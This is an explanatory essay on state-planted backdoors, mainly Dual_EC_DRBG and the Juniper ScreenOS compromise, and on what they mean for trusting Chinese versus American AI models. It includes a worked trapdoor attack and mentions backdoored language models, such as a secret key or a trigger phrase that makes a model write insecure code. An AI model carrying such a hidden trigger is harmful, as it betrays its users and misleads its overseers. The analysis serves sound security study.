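# American and Allied Technology Backdoors, and What They Imply for Trust in AI Models

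## What is a backdoor, and how can a state obtain one?

A backdoor is a deliberate, undisclosed way to get around a product's security or to change its behaviour. Intelligence agencies want backdoors in products that foreigners use, and a state has the best chance of getting one from a company it has power over. This is the usual reason for distrusting Chinese technology, and American officials now apply it to Chinese AI models. A buyer who distrusts a Chinese model because the Chinese state could tamper with it has to ask whether the American state could do the same to an American one. The United States and its allies have a long record with backdoors, some of it proven and some only reported, and their laws let them give companies secret orders.

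The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China made the fullest recent statement of the American case in November 2026, after a seven-month investigation into American firms' use of Chinese models. They compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", and that the developers increasingly answer to Beijing. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that their recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work.

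Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, objected that any AI system probably has hard-to-detect security risks, wherever its developer is based. This seems right, so the committees' argument depends on the claim about who controls the developers. That claim concerns law and past conduct, and one can ask the same question about developers in any country.

American policy emphasises the risk of backdoors in rival countries' AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to assess "adversaries' AI systems" for possible backdoors, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. However, CAISI's general remit covers evaluations of both American and adversary systems, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

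### Backdoors, accidents and trapdoors

A hidden maintenance password in a router is a simple example of a backdoor. The owner lists the permitted users and believes that nobody else can log in, but the manufacturer has built in another password that always works. In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon divide any such mechanism into four parts, all of which it needs to work. In the router, the input source is the login prompt, and the trigger is the comparison of the typed password with the built-in one. The payload is the code that then skips the owner's list, and the privileged state is full control of the router.

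An accidental vulnerability can give an attacker the same control as a backdoor, but nobody intended it. Suppose a programmer forgets to check the length of incoming messages, and an attacker discovers that an overlong message makes the router run his commands. Thomas and Francillon separate the two cases by comparing the system the developer had in mind, the system that runs and the system the user expects. The hidden password is in the first two but not the third, while the flaw caused by the missing length check is only in the system that runs.

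Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, draws much the same line with three tests. A mechanism is a backdoor only if it subverts the purposes its maker disclosed, runs without the owner's consent, and lets someone the maker has not disclosed control it. Consent given under compulsion does not count. On this view, a login system that the owner chose to run and that an intruder later broke into is a compromised system, not a backdoor.

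Official definitions differ on whether a backdoor must be intentional. The *backdoor* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary covers any "undocumented way of gaining access". The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to study cyber policy, required "an intentionally designed vulnerability", as quoted in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*. Both definitions are about access, which is too narrow for AI. A model could serve a foreign state without giving anyone access, for instance by writing insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase.

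Intent is also the hardest part to prove. Someone planting a backdoor can disguise it as an ordinary bug (security engineers call this a "bugdoor"), and manufacturers often explain real backdoors as leftover debugging tools. Thomas and Francillon suggest examining the source code's history, or comparing successive versions of a closed product, to find out what the developer intended. In *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a study of open-source software, 17% of 521 sampled security advisories concerned explicitly malicious behaviour such as attempted backdoors. Most of those came from the npm package registry. The figure covers only attempts that somebody recognised as malicious, so it does not measure how many well-disguised ones exist.

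Some machine-learning researchers also use "backdoor" for triggers that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) defines the term to include "natural" backdoors, which arise in clean models trained on trusted data. Finding a hidden trigger in a model, Chinese or American, therefore does not by itself show that anyone tampered with it.

A trapdoor is a secret value that makes a mathematical computation easy for its holder and infeasible for everyone else. Anyone with a computer can multiply two prime numbers that are hundreds of digits long, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from their product. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on this. The product is part of the public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and only someone who knows the primes can feasibly decrypt it. This trapdoor is not a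 backdoor, because its existence is public and the secret belongs to the user.

A trapdoor becomes a backdoor when a product's designer holds its secret without telling the users. Trapdoors attract intelligence agencies because they could give an agency a weakness that nobody else can use, which American officials call NOBUS, for "nobody but us". The same idea applies to AI, at least in theory. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) defines a backdoor as two procedures. One produces a working model together with a secret "backdoor key", and the other uses the key to alter an input so that the model gives a different answer.

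### Covert and compelled methods

A state can plant a weakness in secret, or it can use the law to make a company help. A covert backdoor is a weakness planted without the knowledge of the product's users, and sometimes of its maker. Legal compulsion takes two forms, and the difference matters for AI companies. Compelled access is a legal order to hand over data that a company already holds or carries, as when a court orders an email provider to produce a mailbox. Compelled alteration is a legal order to change a product so that it gives access or behaves differently. The FBI sought such an order in February 2016 to force Apple to help bypass the security of its own firmware.

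Compelled access needs no backdoor. An email provider ordered to hand over messages could already read them, and its service still works as designed. A compelled alteration that the company must keep secret is a backdoor, even if every step was lawful in the country that ordered it, because it is deliberate and undisclosed, and it gets around the product's security.

Much of what the public knows about the American use of these methods comes from the Snowden disclosures. Edward Snowden worked for a contractor of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications. He copied a large number of classified files and gave them to journalists. From June 2013, the Guardian, the Washington Post and later many other outlets published reports and a small portion of the documents. The files concerned the NSA and its partners abroad, including Britain's GCHQ. American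 prosecutors charged Snowden with theft of government property, and there is little reason to doubt that the files are genuine. However, they are internal papers that show what an agency planned, paid for or claimed to have achieved, which is weaker evidence than an outside engineer's examination of a product.

In one of the files, a budget request titled *SIGINT Enabling* (2013), the NSA asked for $254.9 million for a single signals intelligence (SIGINT) project to "covertly influence and/or overtly leverage" the designs of commercial products. The changes would make the products exploitable, but "to the consumer and other adversaries" their security would remain intact. "Overtly" therefore presumably means with the company's knowledge, not the customer's. The listed tasks include inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems, collecting data through cooperative network carriers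 and influencing standards for public-key technology.

The agency recorded actual funding of $298.6 million for the same project in 2011 and stated that the 2013 request contained no new activities, so this was more than a proposal. The published copy is good evidence that the NSA ran a funded programme with this aim, but it names no company or altered product, so it is not evidence against any particular product.

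### Five routes into a product

The methods on record fall into five routes, which differ mainly in how many people at the company have to know.

A state can obtain a backdoor by influencing a technical standard so that it contains a weakness. Companies that follow the standard then build the weakness into their products without knowing it. The best-known case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that became part of an American standard. Cryptographers widely believe the NSA designed it to contain a trapdoor.

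A state can own the vendor, as the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG. A few insiders know about the backdoor, and the rest of the staff sell the product in good faith.

A state can tamper with a product during delivery or through updates, without changing the maker's design. Software companies guard against this with code signing, attaching a cryptographic signature that lets a computer check who issued the software and whether it has been altered. The operators of the spyware Flame forged a signature that Windows computers accepted as Microsoft's. States can tamper with hardware too. According to a classified document from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, American agencies usually subvert a targeted system remotely, but where that is impossible, field teams physically place hardware implants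 or software modifications in or near it.

A state can order a vendor to hand over data. Under the PRISM programme, the NSA obtains foreigners' communications from American internet companies. A state can also order the vendor to change its product or keep it in a form that allows access. Britain and Australia can issue technical capability notices for this purpose.

The maker's nationality matters most for legal orders, since a government can enforce them only against companies under its jurisdiction. It matters less for tampering, where the maker is also a victim and the attacker needs access to the shipment or the update channel. A compromised standard can end up in products from any country.

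Agencies can also break into a product without planting anything. The Intercept published a separate American budget document that covers a project to analyse commercial network security products for vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them. Choosing a maker from a friendly country does little to protect a buyer from this, because the risk depends on how many mistakes makers leave in their products and how fast they fix them.

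### Open-weight and hosted models

A state's opportunities to obtain a backdoor in an AI model depend on where the model runs as well as on who made it. A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. They are set during training, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone may download, use and modify. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users send it requests over the internet.

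A hosted model gives a state the most opportunities. The provider sees users' traffic, so a state that orders it to hand over data will get some. The provider can also change the model at any time, in principle for a single customer, and that customer has no copy to compare it with. When a user runs an open-weight model on their own machine, the developer receives no data unless other software sends it, and cannot alter the downloaded copy. A state that wants to use such a model against its users has to influence the training or swap the file before it reaches them. Anything it plants may then last a long time. The House Homeland Security Committee pointed out that companies can adapt an open-weight model, rename it and pass it on inside other products, and that each copy keeps the original's behaviour with no indication of its origin.

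A model can also be developed in one country and hosted in another. Airbnb stated in a Reuters report carried by the Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, that the few Chinese models it uses "run only through approved U.S.-based service providers". Under that arrangement, the Chinese state may have had a chance to influence the training, but the customer data is subject to American law. Many people instead use a Chinese developer's own app, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that these users' data may then be sent to China. They judge that running the model locally or with a trusted cloud provider greatly reduces that risk.

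DoorDash, one of the companies the committees questioned, told them it validates model files with cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file's contents. A matching hash shows that the company has the file the developer published. If the published weights contained a backdoor or another flaw, the hash would still match.

People now often choose between a hosted American model and a downloadable Chinese one, so they could easily mistake a difference in hosting for a difference between countries. The pattern is also not fixed. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reported that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights in November 2026.

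### What "less suspicion" can mean

Someone who thinks American models deserve less suspicion than Chinese ones may mean that they are less likely to be tampered with. That claim depends on what each state can order, what it has done before and whether it has a reason to target the product. The probability of tampering should be the same for every user of a product, unless the state can single out particular customers.

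They may instead mean that tampering would harm them less if it happened, which depends on who they are. For a federal official in Washington, Chinese access would be a serious breach, while American access would mostly give the official's own government what it could get by other means. An American journalist with leaked documents could well fear American access more, since American prosecutors can charge her and Chinese prosecutors are far away. An engineering firm in Berlin is foreign to both states. American surveillance law treats its staff as foreigners abroad, though Germany's alliance with the United States may limit what the American government would do with the information.

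A state-owned company in Beijing has to worry about American models, just as an official in Washington has to worry about Chinese ones. *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, treats the American warnings as an attempt to frighten the world away from Chinese models. For a dissident in Beijing, the Chinese state is the more immediate danger, and a model hosted in China may be the worst choice.

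The remaining sense is that tampering would be more likely to come to light. Exposure lets users replace the product, and the risk of exposure may deter a state from trying. But differences in exposure also distort the record people use to judge how likely tampering is. Suppose one state plants ten backdoors and half become public, while another plants twenty and a tenth become public. The public then knows of five cases against the first state and two against the second, although the second planted twice as many. These numbers are invented, but the same problem affects any comparison between a country whose secret files have leaked on a large scale and one whose files mostly have not.

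## How did the Dual_EC_DRBG random-number standard work as a backdoor?

In June 2006, NIST published a standard that included the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC. The NSA supplied two of the generator's constants. Someone who chooses such constants in a particular way can calculate all the generator's later outputs from a single one. The mathematics of this trapdoor is certain, but the NSA has never explained how it chose its constants, so the charge that it planted and used a trapdoor is a strong inference.

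### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

When a browser opens a secure connection to a bank, the two computers use random numbers to create a new secret key. An eavesdropper who can predict those numbers can compute the key and read the traffic, however strong the cipher is. Computers collect only a little true randomness, for instance from the timing of keystrokes, so they use a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that starts from a short random seed, keeps an internal state and calculates a long series of numbers from that state.

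The calculation involves no chance, so anyone who learns the state at some moment can work out every number that follows. Security protocols send some random numbers unencrypted and use others as secret keys (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015, *Dual EC*). The outputs must therefore not reveal the state, or an eavesdropper could use a public number to calculate the secret ones that came after it.

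### The generator step by step

Dual EC does its arithmetic on an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. All calculations are modulo a large prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. A fixed rule adds any two points on the curve to give a third. Adding s copies of a point Q gives the point sQ. A computer can do this quickly even when s has more than 70 digits, but nobody has published a practical way to find s from Q and sQ.

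The standard fixes two points, P and Q. On the curve that most implementations use, called P-256, the state s is a 256-bit number. Each round has two steps:

1. The generator computes sQ, takes the x-coordinate, written x(sQ), cuts off its top 16 bits and outputs the remaining 240 bits (30 bytes).
2. It computes sP and keeps x(sP) as the next state.

Someone who sees an output cannot find s, since that would mean working back from sQ. But because the number of points on the curve is prime, there is always some number d for which P = dQ. Someone who has only P and Q cannot find d, for the same reason, but a designer who picks d first and then calculates one point from the other knows it.

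This d is the trapdoor. Leaving aside the 16 missing bits for now, someone who knows d can take the output x(sQ) and use the curve equation to find the point sQ. Multiplying that point by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP. The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, so they can calculate everything the generator will produce from then on without knowing s.

### A worked example

A reader can follow the attack by hand on a small curve, such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17. The point Q = (5, 1) on this curve has order 19, meaning its multiples run through 18 different points and a zero element before they repeat. The designer secretly picks d = 3 and publishes Q and P = 3Q = (10, 6).

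A user starts the generator with the secret state 2, and this version cuts off no bits:

- 2Q = (6, 3), so the first output is 6.
- 2P = 6Q = (16, 13), so the next state is 16.
- 16Q = (10, 11), so the second output is 10.

The designer sees only the 6. He puts x = 6 into the curve equation and gets 216 + 12 + 2 = 230, which leaves a remainder of 9 modulo 17. The numbers whose squares leave 9 are 3 and 14, so the point was (6, 3) or (6, 14). He multiplies (6, 3) by 3 and gets (16, 13), so the state must now be 16. He computes 16Q = (10, 11) and correctly predicts that the next output will be 10. Starting from (6, 14) would have given him (16, 4), which has the same x-coordinate and therefore the same state.

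On this curve, anyone could find d by computing 2Q and then 3Q, which equals P. P-256 has roughly 2²⁵⁶ points, far too many to list.

### The sixteen missing bits

The real generator omits 16 bits of each x-coordinate from its output, so the attacker has to try 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities. About half of these don't match any point on the curve, which leaves about 32,768 candidates. The attacker multiplies each candidate point by d, treats the result as the next state, calculates the output that state would give, and compares it with the generator's actual next output.

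In *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, Shumow and Ferguson tested this in 2007 with a Q and a secret number of their own. In every experiment, the attack identified the state from 32 bytes of output, made up of one full block and two bytes of the next. They proposed cutting off about half the bits of each block instead of 16. On P-256, an attacker would then have to try about 2¹²⁸ possibilities, too many for any computer. They also suggested generating a new random Q for each copy of the generator.

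### How it became a standard

Most of the known history comes from documents that NIST released after freedom-of-information requests. Bernstein and colleagues, who believe that the NSA planted a backdoor, have assembled the fullest account of that history. The NSA promoted Dual EC through NIST, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In 2003 ISO was well into drafting its own random-number standard, which did not include Dual EC. The American delegation objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement containing Dual EC with the same P and Q. ISO published a standard that included Dual EC in 2005.

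NIST's text listed two NIST employees, Elaine Barker and John Kelsey, as authors and did not mention that the generator came from the NSA. Kelsey was not an expert in this kind of mathematics. In notes on an internal draft, he wrote that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for someone, perhaps from the NSA, to check the passage.

In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson answered that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". In the attack that Shumow and Ferguson later described, anyone who knows that private key can use the backdoor. Johnson added that one could also generate Q in the same way as the curve's standard base point, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Generating Q that way would have made it much harder for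 the designers to know d. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not seen at the time why this mattered.

Other people noticed the problem before NIST published the standard. In a January 2005 patent application, Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, described the trapdoor and ways to exploit or avoid it. According to Kelsey, Ferguson also reported it to ANSI that year, and the NSA responded that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification. The NSA also said it was reasonable to let other users generate their own points.

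NIST added an appendix on how to replace the NSA's points, but advised against doing so. Only the NSA's points qualified for FIPS 140-2 validation, the certificate that many products need before the American government can buy them. A vendor that replaced Q to protect its customers could therefore lose the certificate. This rule was already in a June 2004 draft.

Dual EC also had ordinary faults. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen showed that its output was measurably biased, and two researchers in Eindhoven improved on his result in May. Even with every known optimisation, it was about a hundred times slower than the alternatives. NIST standardised it unchanged in June, alongside three other generators.

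NIST revised the generator in March 2007 in a way that helped an attacker. Programs may mix extra data, such as the time, into the state before each request for random numbers. In the 2006 version, this often blocked the attack because the extra data went in before the multiplication by P, so the attacker could not calculate the result. The 2007 version adds another update of the state at the end of each request. The attacker can calculate the result of that update, leaving only the extra data to guess. The official purpose of the change was to protect earlier outputs if somebody stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues argue that a simpler change would have done this better. None of the attacks that researchers later carried out depended on the revision, which weakens it as evidence of a backdoor.

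In August 2007 Shumow and Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, presented the attack at Crypto, the main American cryptography conference. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor and did not know whether the designer had the secret number d. In November the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (Schneier on Security) that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". NIST replied to him that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and kept the generator in the standard.

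### The 2013 reports and the RSA payment

The Snowden files revived the affair on 5 September 2013, when the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on Bullrun, the NSA's secret programme for defeating encryption, and on the SIGINT Enabling Project. The project's named targets included secure web connections, encrypted chat and virtual private networks. The Times wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the weakness the two Microsoft researchers found. The agency had written the standard and pushed it internationally, privately calling this "a challenge in finesse". The newspaper does not appear to have published the memos, so outsiders depend on its reading of them.

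Cryptographers were more surprised to learn that companies were still using Dual EC. NIST's validation list showed it in dozens of commercial cryptographic libraries, packages of encryption code that other software makers build into their products. Dual EC was the default generator in BSAFE, a library from the American company RSA Security. Juniper's firewalls used a variant of it.

That December, Menn (2013) reported for Reuters in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE, according to two sources familiar with the contract. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year. A longer copy of the story in the Lincoln Daily News adds that RSA adopted the generator before NIST approved it. One official told Reuters that the NSA then used the generator's early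 adoption inside the government to argue for approval. Several current and former employees said that government officials had misled RSA by presenting the generator as an advance in security.

Two days after the story appeared, RSA (2013) "categorically" denied having entered a "secret contract" to put "a known flawed random number generator" into its products. In another passage, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *NSA Spying*, RSA said it had chosen the generator as its default in 2004, when the NSA "had a trusted role" in strengthening encryption. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, called the statement an "artfully worded quasi-denial". The quoted denial would be true if the NSA had paid RSA but RSA had not known about the flaw, which is roughly what the employees told Reuters.

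RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, gave another reason in 2014. He said the market for RSA's encryption tools had shrunk largely to the federal government and its suppliers, and that using Dual EC as the default helped to meet certification requirements. This explains why RSA would support the generator better than it explains why RSA made it the default, since NIST had approved three faster ones. The report of the payment is well sourced, but RSA has not confirmed it, and no contract is public.

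After the September reports, NIST reopened public comment on the standard and appointed an outside review committee, and RSA told its customers to stop using Dual EC. The committee included Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA method. According to *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*, a blog post from Columbia University's mathematics department, he also recommended changing another NIST standard because it relied on curves that the NSA had chosen without explanation. A sequel, *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II*, states that the NSA refused to cooperate with NIST's investigation of how the agency had chosen P and Q. Dual EC remained in the standard until April 2014, according to conference slides by Checkoway and colleagues.

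### Would the attack have worked on real connections?

The 2007 attack needs a long enough stretch of raw output, which real protocols do not necessarily reveal. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson et al., 2014) examined this problem in TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. At the start of a TLS connection, the server sends a session number and a 28-byte random value unencrypted. It also generates a secret from which both sides compute the encryption key. If all of these come from Dual EC, an attacker may be able to work out the secret from the public values.

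The researchers tested the C and Java versions of BSAFE, Microsoft Windows's SChannel, and the open-source library OpenSSL. They did not know the d for the official constants, so they replaced Q in each library with a point whose d they knew. This took extensive reverse engineering for BSAFE and SChannel. They then recorded connections and ran the attacks on a cluster of 16 processors.

| Library | Dual EC the default? | Work in the worst case | Longest time on 16 processors | Processors for an expected time under one second |
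|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | Yes | About 1 million candidate points | 0.04 minutes | 16 |
| BSAFE for Java | Yes | About 2 billion candidate points | 64 minutes | 38,500 |
| SChannel, using earlier connections | No | About 2 billion candidate points | 63 minutes | 37,100 |
| SChannel, using one connection | No | About 9 billion candidate points | 183 minutes | 106,000 |
| Repaired OpenSSL, only the clock unknown | No | About 33,000 candidate points, then 1 million clock values | 0.02 minutes | 3 |
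| Repaired OpenSSL, clock and process number unknown | No | About 33,000 candidate points, then 34 billion combinations | 83 minutes | 44,200 |

The last column is for a faster processor than those in the cluster, and the researchers extrapolated most of its figures from shorter runs.

The differences come from programming details unrelated to the trapdoor. BSAFE for C sends 60 consecutive bytes of output, which always include one complete 30-byte block. The attacker does not know where the block starts, so he tries 30 positions and guesses the 16 missing bits at each. BSAFE for Java reveals only 28 bytes, so he has to guess 32 bits, which is a far larger search. SChannel reuses a secret key for two hours, so an attacker who recovers it can read other connections from that period.

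The certified version of OpenSSL contained a bug that shut Dual EC down as soon as it started, so probably nobody had used Dual EC in that version. The researchers fixed the bug to test the attack. OpenSSL also mixes the time, a counter and a process number into the state, and each bit of these that the attacker does not know doubles the main part of the work.

The electricity for one attack cost between $0.00001 and $1, except on OpenSSL. The attacker could record a connection without interfering with it and decrypt the recording years later. If the server used certain types of signature, the attacker could also recover its long-term signing key and impersonate it. In a summary of the work, Checkoway and colleagues judged that an attacker who knew the secret number d could target individual connections in all the cases they studied, and could probably monitor BSAFE for C traffic in bulk.

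These experiments show what a holder of d could have done, but they give little evidence of how many people were exposed. A scan of 8 million web servers found the identifying mark of BSAFE for Java on only 386. BSAFE for C leaves no reliable mark, so its use is unknown. Windows servers are common, but they use Dual EC only if an administrator switches it on.

BSAFE for Java also contained disabled code for Extended Random, a TLS extension that makes each side send a longer random value in the clear. If enabled, it would have cut the search for the Java version from about 2 billion candidates to about 33,000. The researchers had no evidence that RSA ever shipped it enabled. The US Defense Department requested and funded the proposal for the extension, and an NSA employee co-wrote it. Project Bullrun's *Extended Random* (2014), a page by critics of the NSA, found no security benefit in the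 extension. The page leaves open whether the NSA wrongly believed it made TLS safer or wanted to make Dual EC easier to exploit.

### Did the NSA keep the secret number?

It is beyond reasonable dispute that the design permits a trapdoor and that the NSA supplied the official constants. Anyone can verify the trapdoor with constants of their own, and Kelsey said publicly in 2013 and 2014 that the generator came from the NSA. This does not prove that the agency kept d. It could have created Q from a random private key, as Johnson described, and then destroyed the key. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that nobody has been able to determine how the NSA generated Q.

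Richard George, technical director of the NSA's defensive branch from 2003 to 2011, gave an innocent explanation in a talk in May 2014. He said the agency wanted the generator for its own use and had expected nobody else to adopt something so ugly and slow, and that other users could have whatever parameters they liked. He also said he had challenged critics to generate their own parameters and recover the information in real life, and that "no one has done it yet". Checkoway and colleagues had reported such an attack, using parameters they had generated, in a paper posted the month before.

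George's account is hard to reconcile with other parts of the record. If the NSA expected no outside users, it had little reason to promote the generator at ISO. Reuters reported that it also paid RSA to make the generator the default, which it would have had no reason to do. If the NSA did not mind other people choosing their own constants, it is odd that it stopped Johnson from discussing a safer way to generate Q.

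The fullest statement from a serving official came from Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, in the February 2015 *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. Threatpost's *NSA Official* quotes him as writing that the agency should have dropped Dual EC "immediately after security researchers discovered the potential for a trapdoor". He called the failure to do so "regrettable". Techdirt's *NSA's 'Apology' For Backdooring Crypto Standard Really A 'Sorry We Got Caught'* also quotes him as saying that the Defense Department's cost of switching to another algorithm was not an adequate excuse.

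This apology covers only the agency's conduct after the discovery. Reyzin (2015), in a reply that many other Notices readers signed, pointed out that Wertheimer never directly denied a backdoor. Wertheimer's critics date the discovery he meant to 2007, but the patent office had sent Certicom's application to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, for a secrecy review in the spring of 2005. So the NSA probably knew of the possible trapdoor more than a year before NIST published the standard, even if it had not designed one.

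In a Cryptography Engineering post about Wertheimer's article, Green concluded that Dual EC "very likely" contains an NSA backdoor. That seems right, because the agency chose the constants, blocked a safer method of choosing them, funded a programme to influence standards and did not deny the charge when it had the chance. The evidence that the NSA used the backdoor is much weaker. Nobody has published d, and no public document describes a particular message that the agency decrypted with it.

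## Do planted backdoors stay under the control of whoever planted them?

A company in a country allied with the United States might tolerate a backdoor that only the NSA could use, but it would have more to fear if another state or a criminal gang could take the backdoor over. American officials have defended keeping some weaknesses by arguing that nobody else could exploit them. The best test of that belief is what happened to Dual EC in a line of firewalls from the American company Juniper Networks. Intruders changed one number in Juniper's software, and for more than three years the company shipped its customers a backdoor to which the intruders presumably held the key.

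### The NOBUS doctrine

The NSA breaks foreign communications and also protects American ones. These jobs conflict when friends and enemies use the same products. Buchanan's *Nobody But Us* describes NOBUS as the agency's way of reconciling them. The United States tries to close the weaknesses that other states could exploit, and keeps those too complex, expensive or inaccessible for anyone else to use. Buchanan applies the idea to encryption, software flaws, bulk collection from cables and legal demands to American companies. NSA staff sometimes used the term, but he thinks the idea often guided the agency without anyone naming it.

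Michael Hayden, who directed the NSA from 1999 to 2005, gave the best-known defence. He said the agency has to judge who else could exploit a flaw. His example was a weakness in encryption that an attacker could use only with "four acres" of supercomputers in the basement. In his view, the NSA had no legal or ethical duty to get such a flaw patched and could exploit it to keep Americans safe. Benton's *Why everyone is left less secure when the NSA doesn’t help fix*, a summary of an article about his remarks, calls this view convenient for the agency but a needless danger to Americans' computers.

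Hayden was talking about flaws that already exist. When an agency plants a weakness, it can try to ensure that only it can exploit it. The NSA claimed to do this in its SIGINT Enabling budget request. Buchanan's main example is the random number generator Dual EC. He adds that a country like Russia or Iran could hardly have persuaded the world's companies to adopt such a generator by certifying it.

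*The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2016) argues that nobody can secure their own systems while leaving other people's open to attack, because everyone uses the same software, hardware and protocols. Mathematically, this is too strong, since a rival who knows about Dual EC's trapdoor still cannot use it without the secret number d. But the Juniper case shows how a rival can take over such a backdoor without learning the original d.

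### How Juniper's firewalls came to leak

Juniper bought the firewall maker NetScreen for $4 billion in 2004. NetScreen's devices also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt internet traffic, for example between two offices of the same company. The customers included major banks, nine of the ten top telecommunications companies and the US Defense Department, according to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021). Juniper added Dual EC to the devices' operating system, ScreenOS, in version 6.2, released in October 2008.

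Juniper kept the standard's point P but used its own Q. It also meant to hide Dual EC's output by using it only to seed a second generator, X9.31, whose output the rest of the system would use. In 2013, after the Snowden reports, Juniper cited both measures to reassure its customers. Hiding the output should have defeated the known attacks, which need Dual EC's raw output. Changing Q helps only if nobody knows the d that matches the new Q, and Juniper has never explained how it generated that point.

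Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered dozens of ScreenOS versions and found that the second measure never worked in the default configuration. X9.31 is supposed to fill a 32-byte storage area with each random number, eight bytes at a time, and it runs only while a counter of filled bytes is below 32. Before it starts, a subroutine fetches 32 bytes from Dual EC as its starting values, puts them in the same storage area, and leaves the same counter at 32. X9.31 therefore never runs to overwrite the Dual EC bytes, and the program outputs them raw.

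In version 6.1, only the main routine used the counter, and the program fetched new starting values once every 10,000 calls. Version 6.2 shared the counter between the two routines and fetched new values on every call, so every random number came straight from Dual EC. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS for government use did not notice that X9.31 never ran. Several experienced researchers who suspected a bug in the routine also missed this until Willem Pinckaers pointed it out on Twitter.

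As with TLS, the attack depends on how much raw output crosses the network. When two devices set up a VPN connection, each sends the other an unencrypted nonce, a random number used once. ScreenOS 6.1 sent 20-byte nonces. With a nonce that short, an attacker would be missing 12 of the 32 bytes of a point's x-coordinate and would have to try 2⁹⁶ possibilities. Version 6.2 sent 32-byte nonces, made up of 30 bytes from one point and two from the next, which is what Shumow and Ferguson's attack needed. The researchers knew of no cryptographic advantage in a nonce longer than 20 bytes.

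Another change, in version 6.2, made it easier to attack a single connection. Each device also needs a private random number for Diffie–Hellman, the method the two sides use to agree on an encryption key. The attack reveals only outputs that come after the nonce, so the device must have generated the nonce before the private number. Version 6.2 usually did so, because it began preparing nonces in advance and gave them priority over the private numbers.

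It is hard to tell whether anyone at Juniper intended these changes to enable the attack. The first four (Dual EC with a custom Q, the constant fetching of new values, the shared counter and storage area, and the longer nonces) were each essential to it, and all arrived in one release. Oddly, Juniper's public certification documents for the product did not mention Dual EC, as Matthew Green, one of the researchers, pointed out in a thread that Muffett reposted as *Matt Green on the NSA Juniper Backdoor revelations & strong-arming*. But programmers do reuse counters by mistake, and rewriting the generator to produce 32 bytes at a time might naturally have led to 32-byte nonces. The researchers believed Juniper's own engineers had made the changes, and said that only the company's internal records and staff could explain why.

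### The swapped key and the hidden password

By August 2012, an intruder had altered Juniper's source code, replacing the 32-byte x-coordinate of Q and updating the expected answer in a test that the device uses to check its generator. Anyone who knew the d for Juniper's original Q could no longer read traffic from devices running the new versions. The d for the new Q would work instead, and the intruder presumably had it, since there was little other reason to replace Q.

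Juniper then distributed the altered software to customers as an official release. No test of the output could have revealed the swap, because the numbers look equally random with either Q to anyone who does not know d.

Someone then added a second, ordinary backdoor, a fixed password that gave full control of a device over a remote login with any username. The security company Rapid7 (2015) noted that the password looked like one of the code's many debugging message templates, presumably so that engineers would overlook it. Checkoway and colleagues date this backdoor to before April 2013, Rapid7 to late 2013 and Bloomberg to 2014.

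Juniper announced on 17 December 2015 that a code review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS. Worrall (2015), the company's chief information officer, said in *Important Announcement about ScreenOS* that Juniper had received no reports of anyone exploiting the code. That was little comfort, since the company also said nobody could detect whether an eavesdropper had used the VPN backdoor.

After the announcement, anybody could use the password on a device whose owner had not installed the patch. An employee of the Dutch firm Fox-IT said his company had found the password within six hours, and a search found about 26,000 NetScreen devices on the internet that accepted remote logins. The intruders' Q was equally easy to read in the software, but it was useless without d, so their altered Dual EC was a better NOBUS backdoor than their password.

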